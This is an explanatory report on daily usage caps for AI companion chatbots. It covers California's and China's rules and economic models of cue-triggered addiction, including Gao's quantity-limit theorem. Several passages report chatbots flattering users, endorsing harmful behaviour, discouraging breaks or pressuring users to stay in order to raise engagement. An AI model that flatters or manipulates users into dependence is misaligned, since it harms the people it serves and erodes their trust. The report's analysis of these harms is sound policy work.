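# Daily Usage Caps on AI Companion Apps and Cue-Triggered Compulsive Use

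## Companion apps, usage caps and the rules now in force

An AI companion app is a chatbot that people use for a continuing emotional or social relationship, as a friend, confidant, mentor or partner. The conversation can run for years, and the app often uses details from earlier talks in later ones. A daily usage cap stops the service until the next day once a person reaches a set amount of use. Worry about emotional dependence has led legislators to regulate the time people spend on these apps, mostly for children. Some economists make a separate case for caps that also applies to adults. If part of heavy use is a mistake triggered by the user's surroundings, a cap could leave the user better off by their own standards.

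California's Senate Bill 243 provides the working legal definition of a companion chatbot in the United States. The act (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines it as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it is marketed, the lawyers Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too (*Adam's Law*, 2026). From here on, "companion app" includes any general-purpose chatbot that someone uses as a companion.

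### Who uses them, and what long use is worth

Analysts for California's Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in 2026 that millions of consumers use companion chatbots as friends, mentors and romantic partners. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Chinese users have built virtual lovers modelled on television characters and recreated dead relatives with customised voices. Industry estimates put the Chinese market at 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2025. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) cites a forecast that the market will pass 120 billion yuan by 2027, with users aged 18 to 24 making up about 65 percent of it. Most of the rules on usage time concern minors, although young adults make up most of the market in that forecast.

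Children use chatbots heavily enough to worry officials. The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed over 8,500 minors in 2025. Over 60 percent had used AI, and more than 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). In the United States, a medical study cited by Just Security found that nearly one in five adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7 percent found the advice helpful.

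These figures cover people, money and preferences, but not hours of use per day, which is what a cap limits. Companies are in a position to know those hours. Under China's new rules, a provider's safety assessment must cover how long its users stay, and the provider files that assessment with a provincial regulator.

Longer sessions give a company more room for advertising and more chances to sell extras. California's newest law restricts one such sales technique by forbidding chatbots to ask children for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of talk brings in no extra fee and adds to the company's computing costs, but someone who talks to the app every evening is presumably less likely to cancel than someone who has stopped using it. A company that depends on renewals therefore has a reason to give its staff targets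 for engagement, such as time spent or days of use per month.

Flattery helps to meet such targets. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces it to developers tuning models on human feedback, which ends up favouring answers that validate the user. It cites Stanford computer scientists who found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than human answers did. People who used the flattering systems came to trust them more and to want to use them more. That research covers AI answers in general and does not measure time spent in companion apps, but it shows how a commercial incentive could favour a trait that keeps people talking.

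### Use set off by a cue, and use that is chosen

Whether long use is a problem depends partly on how it comes about. For example, a man has talked to a companion app in bed for months. On Tuesday he wants to be asleep by eleven because he has to get up early the next day. He lies down with his phone, and being in bed at that hour prompts him to open the app without having decided to. He uses it until half past one. On Saturday afternoon he decides to use the app to rehearse a difficult conversation with his brother, and he stops after forty minutes.

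On Saturday he chose to use the app deliberately, outside the pull of habit and with the later effects in mind. Tuesday's use began with a cue, which is anything that past use has tied to the reward of using, such as a notification, a time of day or a low mood. The cue put him in a triggered state, in which he uses the app regardless of what he would prefer. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel built a formal model of addiction on this distinction.

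Time spent on the app does not show which kind of use it was. A widow who spends three hours with the app every evening, and would choose to do so again when thinking clearly, is a heavy user but is not making a mistake in this sense. Someone else may use the app for only twenty minutes a day and regret all of it.

### Five measures that people confuse

News reports and even legal summaries run together several kinds of limit that have quite different effects.

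| Measure | What happens | Who sets it | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | The service stops when the day's total time or messages reach a limit | Law or company | Not until the next day |
| Session limit | One conversation ends when it reaches a set length | Law or company | Usually, by starting another |
| Break reminder | A notice suggests a pause | Law or company | Yes, by ignoring it |
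| Self-set limit | A limit that the user chose in advance takes effect | The user | Depends on how easily the user can undo it |
| Outright ban | A product, or one kind of product, is unavailable to a group of people | Law or company | No |

Suppose a teenager talks to an app for fifty minutes at six, eight and ten o'clock, for a total of two and a half hours. None of her conversations is long enough to trigger a one-hour session limit or a reminder set for two or three hours of continuous use. A two-hour daily cap stops her third conversation after twenty minutes. If she had talked for the same total time without a pause, she would have seen a two-hour reminder and could have dismissed it. The session limit would have interrupted her at one hour, and the cap would have stopped her at two.

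The measures also differ in whether and when the user has to make a decision. A reminder leaves the decision to the person using the app at that moment, and it may change nothing if that person is in a triggered state. With a self-set limit, the man with the early start could decide on Saturday how much he can use the app on Tuesday, while a cap requires no decision from him on either day.

### California: from a reminder to a default cap

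Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rule on time applies when an operator, the company that offers the chatbot, knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then show a clear notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction, suggesting a break and repeating that the chatbot is not human. The act does not require this notice for adults or for minors whose age the operator does not know.

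On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a much stricter law, Senate Bill 1119, as part of a package of bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Its short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager from California who killed himself and whose family holds a chatbot partly responsible. The bill had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

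The CalMatters legislative database (2026) carries the text of the act, which is Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits users under 18 must give them default settings that only a parent can change. Those defaults limit a single continuous session to one hour and cap total chatting time at two hours a day. They also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though operators with effective safeguards may relax the memory rule for users aged 16 and over.

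The one-hour and two-hour limits survived the last months of bargaining, and the rule on notifications became stricter. The version of 25 June, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, already had both limits but barred notifications only during specified hours. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records that the Assembly amended the bill again on 17 and 28 August, and the final text switches notifications off altogether. That change restricts cues rather than the amount of use. A separate clause also requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often.

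Several details determine how tight the cap will be:

- A parent can raise, lower or remove each limit. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the defaults stay as they are. A 17-year-old whose parents never set up an account therefore has a firm two-hour cap, while an eight-year-old with permissive parents may have none.
- The two hours cover all the companion chatbots under one operator's control. A child who uses apps from two companies can have two hours on each.
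- The act's definitions do not include one for a "single continuous usage session", so the text leaves open how long a pause must last before the one-hour clock starts again.

The act also affects adults, because an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. Under the second option, an adult is subject to the two-hour cap until the operator has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. Eichen and Leong expect that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or the app store, so many adults may never notice the rule. Determining age is harder in web browsers, where the signal may be missing. California's Attorney General has proposed regulations for such cases that would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own declaration. An operator that excludes children entirely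 avoids the time limits, but it must check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes the earlier act's provisions on minors, including the three-hour reminder. Its own time limits begin six months later. As written, California will require neither the old reminder nor the new limits during the first half of 2027.

### China: a reminder for everybody and a ban for minors

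The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic interaction services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services are exempt if they don't offer this kind of interaction.

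Article 18 requires a reminder about time spent for every two hours of continuous use, but accounts differ on which users it covers. Latham & Watkins' client alert *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) limits the reminder to users who show signs of excessive dependence, and Sixth Tone reads it the same way. The article has two separate sentences in the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The first requires a prominent notice that the content comes from AI when the provider detects dependence. The second requires the two-hour reminder, with no condition about dependence or age. Just Security also describes the reminder as applying to users of every age, and the wording of the full text makes this the better reading. On either reading, users can keep talking after the reminder, so China has no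 daily cap for adults.

Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives. For other companion services, children under 14 need a guardian's consent. Providers must also build a minors' mode with an option to limit time, but the Measures give no number of hours. Parents must be able to see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

Other articles bar providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service, and from catering to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. Fines for serious breaches run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan where the breach has harmed someone's life or health. These sums are small for a large company,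 so the power to order a service to stop is the heavier sanction.

Doubao and Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026, withdrew the personas their users had built, which no article of the Measures requires for adults. Tencent had already done the same on its chatbot Yuanbao. Qwen closed its companion service at once, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their data to a sister app. Sixth Tone found that the operators of several other chatbots then reported an influx of users from both. On social media, some people mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, and some parents were relieved. For adults who had relied on these personas, the effect was closer to a ban than to a two-hour notice. Those who moved to another app may be spending as much time as before.

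### Other American states

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve laws require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

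These laws do little to limit time spent on the apps. Some require providers to repeat the disclosure during long conversations, which interrupts users but doesn't cap their use. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, generally including tools for parents to manage screen time. Parents choose the limit, and there is no default number of hours like California's. The protections for minors also tend to cover design features, such as points or rewards that encourage more use, an example given by Tobey and colleagues. Oregon and Washington also restrict messages in which the chatbot acts as though the user were abandoning it. Just Security notes that no American statute has a general rule against inducing dependence in adults like China's.

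California's two-hour default is the closest these laws come to a true daily cap, and it applies to adults only when an operator has not established their age. If it were extended to all adults, it would have stopped the man in bed at 1:00 a.m. instead of 1:30 and left his Saturday rehearsal alone. A thirty-minute cap would have saved him two hours of sleep on Tuesday but cut ten minutes from the rehearsal. The widow would lose an hour every evening under the first cap and two and a half hours under the second, all of it time she would have chosen to spend. Which users would a daily cap make better off, and under what conditions?

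## How the cue-triggered model of addiction works

To tell which users a daily cap would help, an economist has to separate deliberate use from triggered use. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, do so for addictive substances, starting from three premises about people with an addiction:

1. Their use is often a mistake, meaning that they do something other than what they would prefer. At other times they use because they want to.
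2. Experience with the substance sensitises them to cues, and the cues trigger the mistaken use.
3. They understand this weakness and try to manage it.

Failed attempts to quit are part of the evidence for the first premise. *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), Bernheim and Rangel's version of the theory for policy readers, reports that in 2000, 70 percent of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 percent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 percent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Some of those smokers may have changed their minds about quitting, but people with addictions also describe their use as a mistake, sometimes while they are using.

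Evidence for the second premise comes from American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War. Once home, they relapsed much less than other young male addicts. A plausible explanation is that they had left behind the places and routines tied to the drug, although leaving a war may have helped in other ways.

The third premise is based on how people restrain themselves. Some check into locked clinics because they expect cravings and don't trust themselves to resist. Some drinkers take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. Giving up options in this way can help someone who expects to make mistakes, though it never benefits the consumer in textbook economics.

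### A forecast of pleasure that drugs distort

Bernheim and Rangel trace the mistakes to a fast system in the brain, which they call the hedonic forecasting mechanism. It learns which actions, in which surroundings, have quickly brought pleasure, and it produces an impulse to repeat them, which people may experience as a gut feeling. People can override the impulse through slower reasoning, which relies on the frontal cortex and can take long-term consequences into account. The fast system often leads to good choices, and people whose brain injuries have damaged it struggle with simple decisions.

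In the cue-triggered model, this mechanism is at least partly the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway that runs from near the base of the brain to the frontal cortex and other regions. In experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, animals, often monkeys, received a cue and then a reward a few seconds later. At first the dopamine system fired when the reward arrived. After repeated trials it fired at the cue instead, in proportion to the size of the coming reward. When the experimenters then increased the reward, the system fired twice, once at the cue at the old level and again at the reward by the amount the forecast had fallen short. With more trials, the response to the cue grew to match the larger reward and the second burst disappeared, showing how experience normally corrects the forecast.

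An addictive drug disrupts this correction because it triggers dopamine firing directly, regardless of how much pleasure it gives. The system learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers, so a cue tied to past use creates a strong impulse to use again. Knowing that the forecast is wrong doesn't correct it. The user can only try to override the impulse, which is harder when the impulse is stronger.

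The cue-triggered model depends on a distinction that the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson drew between wanting, the pull towards using, and liking, the enjoyment of using. Researchers measured liking in rats from the animals' facial expressions when they tasted something sweet or sour. Injecting amphetamine into part of the dopamine system made rats want a reward more without making them like it more. In studies of people who used amphetamine or nicotine, drugs that block dopamine did not change how much pleasure the users reported.

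Some later researchers think a single faulty forecast explains too little of addiction. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* argues that drug use can continue because of errors at several points in the brain's decision system, and that an imbalance between an impulsive and a rational system is only one of these. A review, *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, agrees that cues can trigger wanting when liking has faded, but says habit, withdrawal and stress also play a large part. For example, a person who drinks to stop withdrawal tremors has correctly forecast that drinking will bring relief, so a distorted forecast doesn't explain that drink well.

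The model's equations fit any process in which past use makes a cue more likely to force further use, not only this particular fault. That matters for companion apps, which put no chemical into the brain. An earlier version of the theory, in Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), used the same two modes of decision but placed the fault in attention, where a cue fixes the person's mind on using and on the high, so that he never properly considers the alternatives. Whatever the process, calling the forced use a mistake requires evidence that something has gone wrong in the decision.

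### One period of the model

Each period begins with the person in some addictive state, a number that sums up past use. It changes slowly, while the triggered state, which the authors call the hot mode, comes and goes. While thinking clearly, the person chooses how to live during the period:

- **Exposure** is the most enjoyable choice and brings the most cues. An example is going to a party where people have the drug. The person can go intending to use or intending to abstain.
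- **Avoidance**, such as staying at home, is less enjoyable and brings fewer or weaker cues. Nobody chooses it while planning to use, since exposure is the more pleasant way to do that.
- **Rehabilitation** is the least enjoyable and costs the most, but it guarantees abstention for the period.

For a man who talks to his companion app in bed, exposure would mean keeping the phone on his pillow, avoidance would mean leaving it in the kitchen, and rehabilitation might mean giving it to a friend for the night.

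He then meets cues at random. Each cue produces an impulse, and he carries out his plan unless the impulse exceeds a certain threshold, in which case he enters the triggered state and uses regardless of the plan. The economist Daniele Pennesi (2020), in *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, likens this to a special case of his own model, in which a "cold" self decides when the cue is below a certain intensity and a "hot" self decides when it is above. The trigger probability is the chance that an impulse will cross the threshold during a period. Avoidance lowers it, and it rises with the addictive state because past use has sensitised the person to more cues.

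Using the substance moves a person up one addictive state, and abstaining moves them down one. Someone who has used it even once never quite returns to the state of a person who hasn't. In higher states, people have worse health and less money, and the substance gives them a bigger boost compared with abstaining.

Bernheim and Rangel write the whole problem as one equation. Leaving aside the two ends of the scale, it is

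$$V_s=\max_{(a,x)}\left\{u_s^a+\sigma_s^{a,x}\,b_s^a+\delta\left[(1-\sigma_s^{a,x})\,V_{s-1}+\sigma_s^{a,x}\,V_{s+1}\right]\right\}$$

Here $V_s$ is the value of the rest of the person's life, starting in addictive state $s$, if he plans as well as he can. He chooses a way of living $a$ and an intention $x$, which is 1 if he means to use and 0 if he means to abstain. $u$ is the value of that way of living without the substance, and $b$ is the extra benefit from using. The factor $\delta$, which is below 1, reduces the weight of the future. The probability $\sigma$ that he ends up using is 1 if he plans to use, the trigger probability $p$ if he tries to abstain, and 0 in rehabilitation.

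Planning to use is his best choice when

$$b_s^E\;\ge\;\delta\,(V_{s-1}-V_{s+1}),$$

where $E$ stands for exposure. The benefit now has to be at least as large as the loss from starting the next period two states higher than he would have after abstaining.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using the app on Tuesday gives the man in bed 5 units of benefit and causes later harm equal to 8 units in today's terms. Each lapse leaves him 3 units worse off overall, so he wants to abstain. He has a 40 percent chance of lapsing with the phone on the pillow and a 20 percent chance with it in the kitchen. Moving the phone to the kitchen therefore reduces his expected loss by 0.6 units, and he moves it if he would miss having it nearby by less than that. He can make this decision knowing only how likely he is to lapse with the phone in each place.

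The authors prove several results from the equation. A higher trigger probability in the more addicted states can only make a person in a less addicted state more cautious, because he anticipates the risk. A higher trigger probability in the less addicted states has the opposite effect on someone in a more addicted state, who has less to gain by working his way down and may stop trying. If someone's best plan would be to use in every state even without cues, adding cues does not make that person worse off. The widow who would choose her three hours again every evening might be such a person, since a cue would only prompt her to do what she would have done anyway.

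### Simulations of heroin and cigarettes

In 2005, Bernheim and Rangel simulated a slightly richer version of the model. The simulated person lives through 2,000 periods of about a week each, or 40 years, and earns $800 a week if drug use does no damage. Addictive states range from 0, for someone who has never used, to 50. Using in a given week brings a 5 percent chance of moving up one state, and abstaining brings a 5 percent chance of moving down one, so constant use takes a person from state 0 to state 50 in 20 years on average. Avoidance halves the chance of unintended use. Passing moods also affect each decision, so the results are probabilities.

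One case of the model is meant to resemble heroin and another is meant to resemble cigarettes. In both, the boost from using and the trigger probability rise quickly, reaching over half of their eventual effect by state 6 and over 90 percent by state 15.

| | Heroin-like good | Cigarette-like good |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of triggered use | 80% a week | 25% a week |
| Harm to health and well-being | Builds up at a moderate pace | Builds up slowly |
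| Spending on the good | $200 a week | $70 a week |
| Eventual loss of resources | $400 a week | $100 a week |
| Low addictive states | Chooses exposure; uses some of the time | Chooses to use; uses nearly all the time |
| Middle states | Shifts to avoidance between states 5 and 10, then to rehabilitation | Goes on choosing to use until about state 25, then tries to abstain |
| High states | Mostly gives up resisting; use is almost certain above state 35 | Uses on and off, with some rehabilitation from about state 35; some resignation at the very top |

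After 20 years, most users of the heroin-like good are still in fairly low addictive states because they saw the danger early and backed away. A small number had bad luck with cues and became highly addicted. Most users of the cigarette-like good reach moderately high addictive states because they saw little reason to stop while the harm was still far off. They then alternate between smoking on purpose and trying to quit.

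At a weekly trigger probability of 80 percent, someone who kept choosing exposure and tried to abstain by willpower would have about a 1 in 600 chance of going four weeks without a lapse. Avoidance would lower the weekly risk to 40 percent and raise the chance of four clean weeks to about 13 percent. For the cigarette-like good at its worst, the chance of four clean weeks is about 32 percent with exposure and 59 percent with avoidance.

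At the top of the heroin scale, much of the use is deliberate in the model's sense. The user plans it because trying to abstain would probably fail, and abstaining once would do him little good. So someone may make a clear-headed decision to use because the alternatives have become hopeless, not because he is content with the habit. He might choose differently if the cues were weaker.

The paper describes these results as preliminary and "merely suggestive" because the model had not yet been carefully fitted to data. For the heroin-like good, a 1 percent rise in price reduces use by 0.97 percent. For the cigarette-like good, price has almost no effect, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. The paper also gets the timing wrong. It says reaching state 25 takes nearly 20 years of constant use, but with a 5 percent chance each week of moving up one state, the average is 500 weeks, or about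 ten years. The simulations show that one mechanism can produce quite different patterns of addiction, but not how often any real smoker or heroin user acts by mistake.

*Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* notes that the 2004 model does not explicitly account for people who recover without treatment. The paper adds a process in which the benefit of using fades with age while the person's control over the impulse grows.

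### Which choices count as evidence of what people want

Economists usually judge a policy by the wishes of the people it affects, which they infer from people's choices. This method is called revealed preference. For example, someone who buys tea when coffee costs the same presumably prefers tea. Applying this method to every choice implies that a heroin user who injects has weighed the drawbacks and benefits and decided the drug is worth it.

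Bernheim and Rangel keep the affected person's wishes as the standard, but they infer those wishes only from deliberate choices, not triggered ones. Triggered use isn't bad by definition, since it may give pleasure, which the model counts as a benefit to the user. But an observer cannot infer from triggered use whether the user thinks the pleasure is worth what they give up for it.

Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, illustrate the point with American pedestrians in London. Many look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right, and some are injured or killed. They want to cross safely but look the wrong way out of a habit formed at home, and anyone pulled back from the path of a lorry would be grateful once they understood why. Strict revealed preference would imply that these pedestrians have a strong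 taste for looking left or want to be hurt, neither of which is believable.

The standard also requires an estimate of how often cues prevail. One proposed method is to compare people's intentions with what they do next. If many smokers decide to quit unconditionally and are smoking again within a week, the relapse rate gives some idea of how often cues trigger mistakes. The measure is inexact because some of those smokers will have deliberately changed their minds.

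### The objection that someone else must decide what is a mistake

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject the whole approach. In their view, revealed preference defines people's interests as what they do, so an outsider has "no objective standard of self-interested behavior" for finding that someone acted against their own interest. A record of choices can't show this either. If a smoker throws away his cigarettes on Monday and buys more on Tuesday, an economist can always say that he wanted different things on the two days. Bernheim and Rangel fully accept this point about choices.

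Bernheim and Rangel also acknowledge a political danger. If officials may override people's choices in favour of what those people "truly" want, they could use the same argument against someone's reading, religion or sexual orientation. Bernheim and Rangel observe that psychiatrists, until fairly recently, classified homosexuality as a disorder mainly because it departed from a norm, without hard evidence of a fault in how people decide.

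The authors reply that evidence about how people decide can show whether a choice is a mistake, which can't be determined from choices alone. They argue that before overruling a choice, an analyst should have to identify a process involved in decisions, such as forecasting, memory or attention, and show that it malfunctions in circumstances that can be specified in advance. They think addiction meets this test because dopamine research shows that the forecast of pleasure differs from the pleasure that follows. Someone's taste in music doesn't meet it, even if a critic considers that taste poor.

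This is a good answer to the charge that the standard is arbitrary, since it gives the outsider something to prove. It works less well for individual cases. The pedestrian has one obvious aim, and looking the wrong way doesn't serve it. Someone who uses a drug or talks to a companion gets something from it, so an observer has to know how much the use is worth to that person as well as whether a cue triggered it. Laboratory evidence that cues distort people's forecasts doesn't show which instances of one person's use were mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that it is very difficult to tell whether any given instance of use is rational.

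A critic could also accept that cues change behaviour and still ask why only the clear-headed person's wishes should count. In Pennesi's model, an analyst can judge welfare by the cold self alone or by a combination of the cold and hot selves. An advertisement that excites the hot self is always harmful by the first standard but not by the second. Bernheim and Rangel offer an argument for favouring the cold preferences that does not assume the hot ones are mistaken. Suppose that both are real preferences and that an analyst weights each by how much of the time it prevails. If hot episodes last only a moment, as when someone decides to take a drug, the cold preferences get nearly all the weight.

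That argument is weaker if the episodes are long. If the man in bed is in the triggered state for the whole two and a half hours, that state takes up about a tenth of his day, and an analyst who weights by time could not ignore it. If the cue only makes him open the app and he then stays because he is enjoying himself, the triggered moment is short and much of the session may be deliberate. The model can't be used to tell which is right, because it treats each period as a single decision.

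### Use without amounts

In the 2004 model and in the simulations, a person either uses in a given period or doesn't, so a five-minute chat and a two-and-a-half-hour one would have the same effect on the addictive state. A limit can only allow or forbid use for the whole period. Neither can therefore show whether a thirty-minute or two-hour cap would leave the user better off. Eric Gao's 2024 extension lets the amount of use vary, which makes it possible to study how tight a cap should be.

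## The result that a cap raises welfare, and what it assumes

The strongest theoretical case for a cap comes from *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods*, by the Stanford economist Eric Gao (2024). Laws often limit how much of an addictive good a person may have at once. California, for example, lets people possess up to 28.5 grams of recreational cannabis. Economists had mostly studied bans, legalisation and taxes instead. Gao proves that, under certain assumptions, tightening a quantity limit cannot make a user worse off as long as the limit still allows the amount that would be best if only today mattered.

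The theorem builds on Bernheim and Rangel's cue-triggered model, but they did not prove the theorem themselves. The policies they survey include taxes, controlled sale and advertising rules, but not a cap on daily consumption. Gao's paper contains proofs and a simulation but no data on users, and it doesn't discuss chatbots. The theorem applies to companion apps only if the apps and their users fit its assumptions.

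### The amount, the cap and the addictive state

The model divides time into periods, which for a daily cap would be days. A person starts the day in addictive state $s$ and chooses exposure or rehabilitation. Gao drops the middle option, avoidance, and adds a choice of how much to use. A person who chooses exposure and stays out of the triggered state picks an amount $q$ from zero to the cap $Q$. For a companion app, $q$ could be the number of half-hours of chat.

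A cue puts the person in the triggered state with probability $P(s)$, which rises with the addictive state, as before, but does not depend on the cap. Once triggered, the person always uses the app exactly up to the cap, $Q$, so lowering the cap shortens every lapse.

The next day's addictive state is

$$s' = \lambda s + q,$$

where $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of today's state that remains tomorrow. In Gao's numerical example $\lambda$ is 0.8. Someone in state 25 who abstains moves to 20, then 16, then 12.8, so about half of the addictive state is gone after three days. Someone who uses 5 units every day stays at 25, because the 5 units lost overnight equal the 5 units added. Unlike in Bernheim and Rangel's version, a long session raises the state more than a short one.

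The cap also limits how addicted a person can become. If someone used the full cap $Q$ every day, their state would approach $Q/(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, that limit is 50 under a cap of 10 units and 30 under a cap of 6.

### The value function

As before, $V$ is the value of the rest of a person's life under their best plan, but it now depends on a permanent cap $Q$ as well as on the state $s$. It satisfies

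$$V(s,Q)=\max\Big\{(1-P(s))\big[u(s,q^*)+\delta V(\lambda s+q^*,Q)\big]+P(s)\big[u(s,Q)+\delta V(\lambda s+Q,Q)\big],\;\;u(s,R)+\delta V(\lambda s,Q)\Big\}$$

The two expressions separated by the comma are the values of exposure and rehabilitation, and the person picks the larger. The parts are:

- $u(s,q)$ is today's payoff from using $q$ in state $s$. It includes the enjoyment of using, the money spent and the direct effect of the addictive state on health and income.
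- $q^*$ is the amount the person chooses deliberately. It maximises $u(s,q)+\delta V(\lambda s+q,Q)$, so it takes account of tomorrow's addictive state as well as today's payoff.
- $\delta$ is the discount factor, as in the earlier equation.
- The bracket multiplied by $1-P(s)$ is the value of a day when no cue triggers use. The bracket multiplied by $P(s)$ is the value of a day when one does, and in that bracket the cap $Q$ replaces the chosen amount.
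- $u(s,R)$ is today's payoff from rehabilitation after paying for it. No use takes place, so the state falls to $\lambda s$. (In one display of this equation the paper leaves out the cost of rehabilitation, but its definition of the payoff includes it.)

The same function $u$ measures the payoff on triggered and untriggered days, so the enjoyment of a triggered session still counts.

### The theorem

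The theorem has two conditions. A higher addictive state must lower today's payoff, with everything else equal. There must also be some amount $\bar q$ beyond which further use makes today worse, and this has to hold in every addictive state. If both conditions hold, then for any two caps with $\bar q \le Q < Q'$,

$$V(s,Q)\;\ge\;V(s,Q') \quad\text{for every } s.$$

Lowering the cap to $\bar q$ from any higher level never reduces welfare. If today's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as use increases, the lowest possible $\bar q$ is the myopic optimum, the amount of use that would be best if only today counted. If the myopic optimum differs between addictive states, $\bar q$ has to be the highest of these optima.

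Proposition 1(3), as printed, has the direction wrong. The text describes $V$ as "increasing in Q", which would mean that looser caps make people better off. The proof in the appendix shows that $V$ is non-increasing in $Q$, and the abstract and simulation are consistent with the proof. "Non-increasing" allows for no change, so a tighter cap might leave a particular user as well off as before.

Gao extends the result to a population in which people's tastes differ. If some amount is more than anyone would rationally choose for today, a cap at that amount cannot hurt anyone. For a drug, Gao suggests setting the cap at the amount at which people start to overdose, but chatting has no obvious equivalent.

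### Why a tighter cap does no harm

Suppose two people differ only in their daily caps, one of five hours and the other of three, and nobody gains today from a third hour. The person with the tighter cap can follow the same plan as the other, and loses nothing on days when the plan holds. When a cue overrides the plan, that person's lapse ends two hours earlier, and they start the next day less addicted.

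The formal proof uses a standard method called value iteration. The method first finds the best plan and its value for a single day, supposing that the future is worth nothing. It then uses that value as the value of the future to find the best plan for two days, then three, and so on. Because $\delta$ is below 1, more distant days matter less and less, and the values converge to $V$. If lowering the cap does no harm with any given number of days left, and adding a day at the start preserves this property, then $V$ has it too.

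The added day has three possible outcomes:

1. If the person chose deliberately, they used no more than $\bar q$. Any more would have lowered today's payoff and led to a worse state tomorrow, so they had no reason to choose it. A cap at or above $\bar q$ leaves this choice open, and the future under the tighter cap is at least as good.
2. If a cue triggered use, the person used the full cap. Lowering the cap improves today's payoff, because the amount was past the point where more use makes the day worse. It also gives the person a lower addictive state tomorrow and a future with smaller lapses.
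3. If the person chose rehabilitation, today's payoff is the same under either cap. The tighter cap can help only through the future, when the person may return to exposure.

The value of exposure is an average of the first two outcomes, weighted by the trigger probability, and the cap doesn't change the weights. A lower cap makes neither outcome worse, so it doesn't reduce the average. It doesn't reduce the value of rehabilitation either, so the better of the two options is at least as good as before.

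The argument relies on the claim that a higher addictive state makes the rest of a person's life worse, which Gao proves separately. A higher state directly lowers today's payoff and raises the chance of a trigger. Raising that chance cannot make the person better off, because the triggered outcome is never better than the deliberate one. A user choosing deliberately could also have used the full cap.

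The proof assumes that welfare is judged by the person's own plan, so someone who rejects that standard has no reason to accept the conclusion.

### A worked example

In the paper's numerical example, today's payoff from exposure is

$$u(s,q)=\sqrt{100-s}+9q-q^2.$$

The square root term represents the direct harm from addiction, falling from 10 in state 0 to about 8.7 in state 25. The rest, $9q-q^2$, is the payoff from use after subtracting a price of 1 per unit. The first unit adds 8, the fifth adds nothing, and the tenth takes away 10. The best amount for today is 4.5 units, which gives 20.25.

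If one unit is half an hour of chat, the myopic optimum is two and a quarter hours. Most companion apps with a flat subscription don't charge by the half-hour, so the price would stand for lost sleep or other activities the person gave up.

The trigger probability in the example is $P(s)=\sqrt{s}/15$. It is one third in state 25, which a person reaches by averaging two and a half hours a day. The table shows how different caps affect this person, assuming that on untriggered days they use 4.5 units, the best amount for that day alone. A person who also considered the next day would use a little less. The table omits the square root, which is the same in every row.

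| Cap | Hours of chat | Payoff on a triggered day | Average payoff today | State after a triggered day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −10 | 10.2 | 30 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 16.2 | 28 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 19.5 | 26 |
| 4.5 | 2¼ | 20.25 | 20.25 | 24.5 |

With a cap of 10, for instance, the average is two thirds of 20.25 plus one third of −10, or about 10.2. After an untriggered day the state is 24.5 in every row. The average next state is 26.3 under the five-hour cap, so this person is becoming more addicted, and 25 under the three-hour cap, so their level of addiction stays the same.

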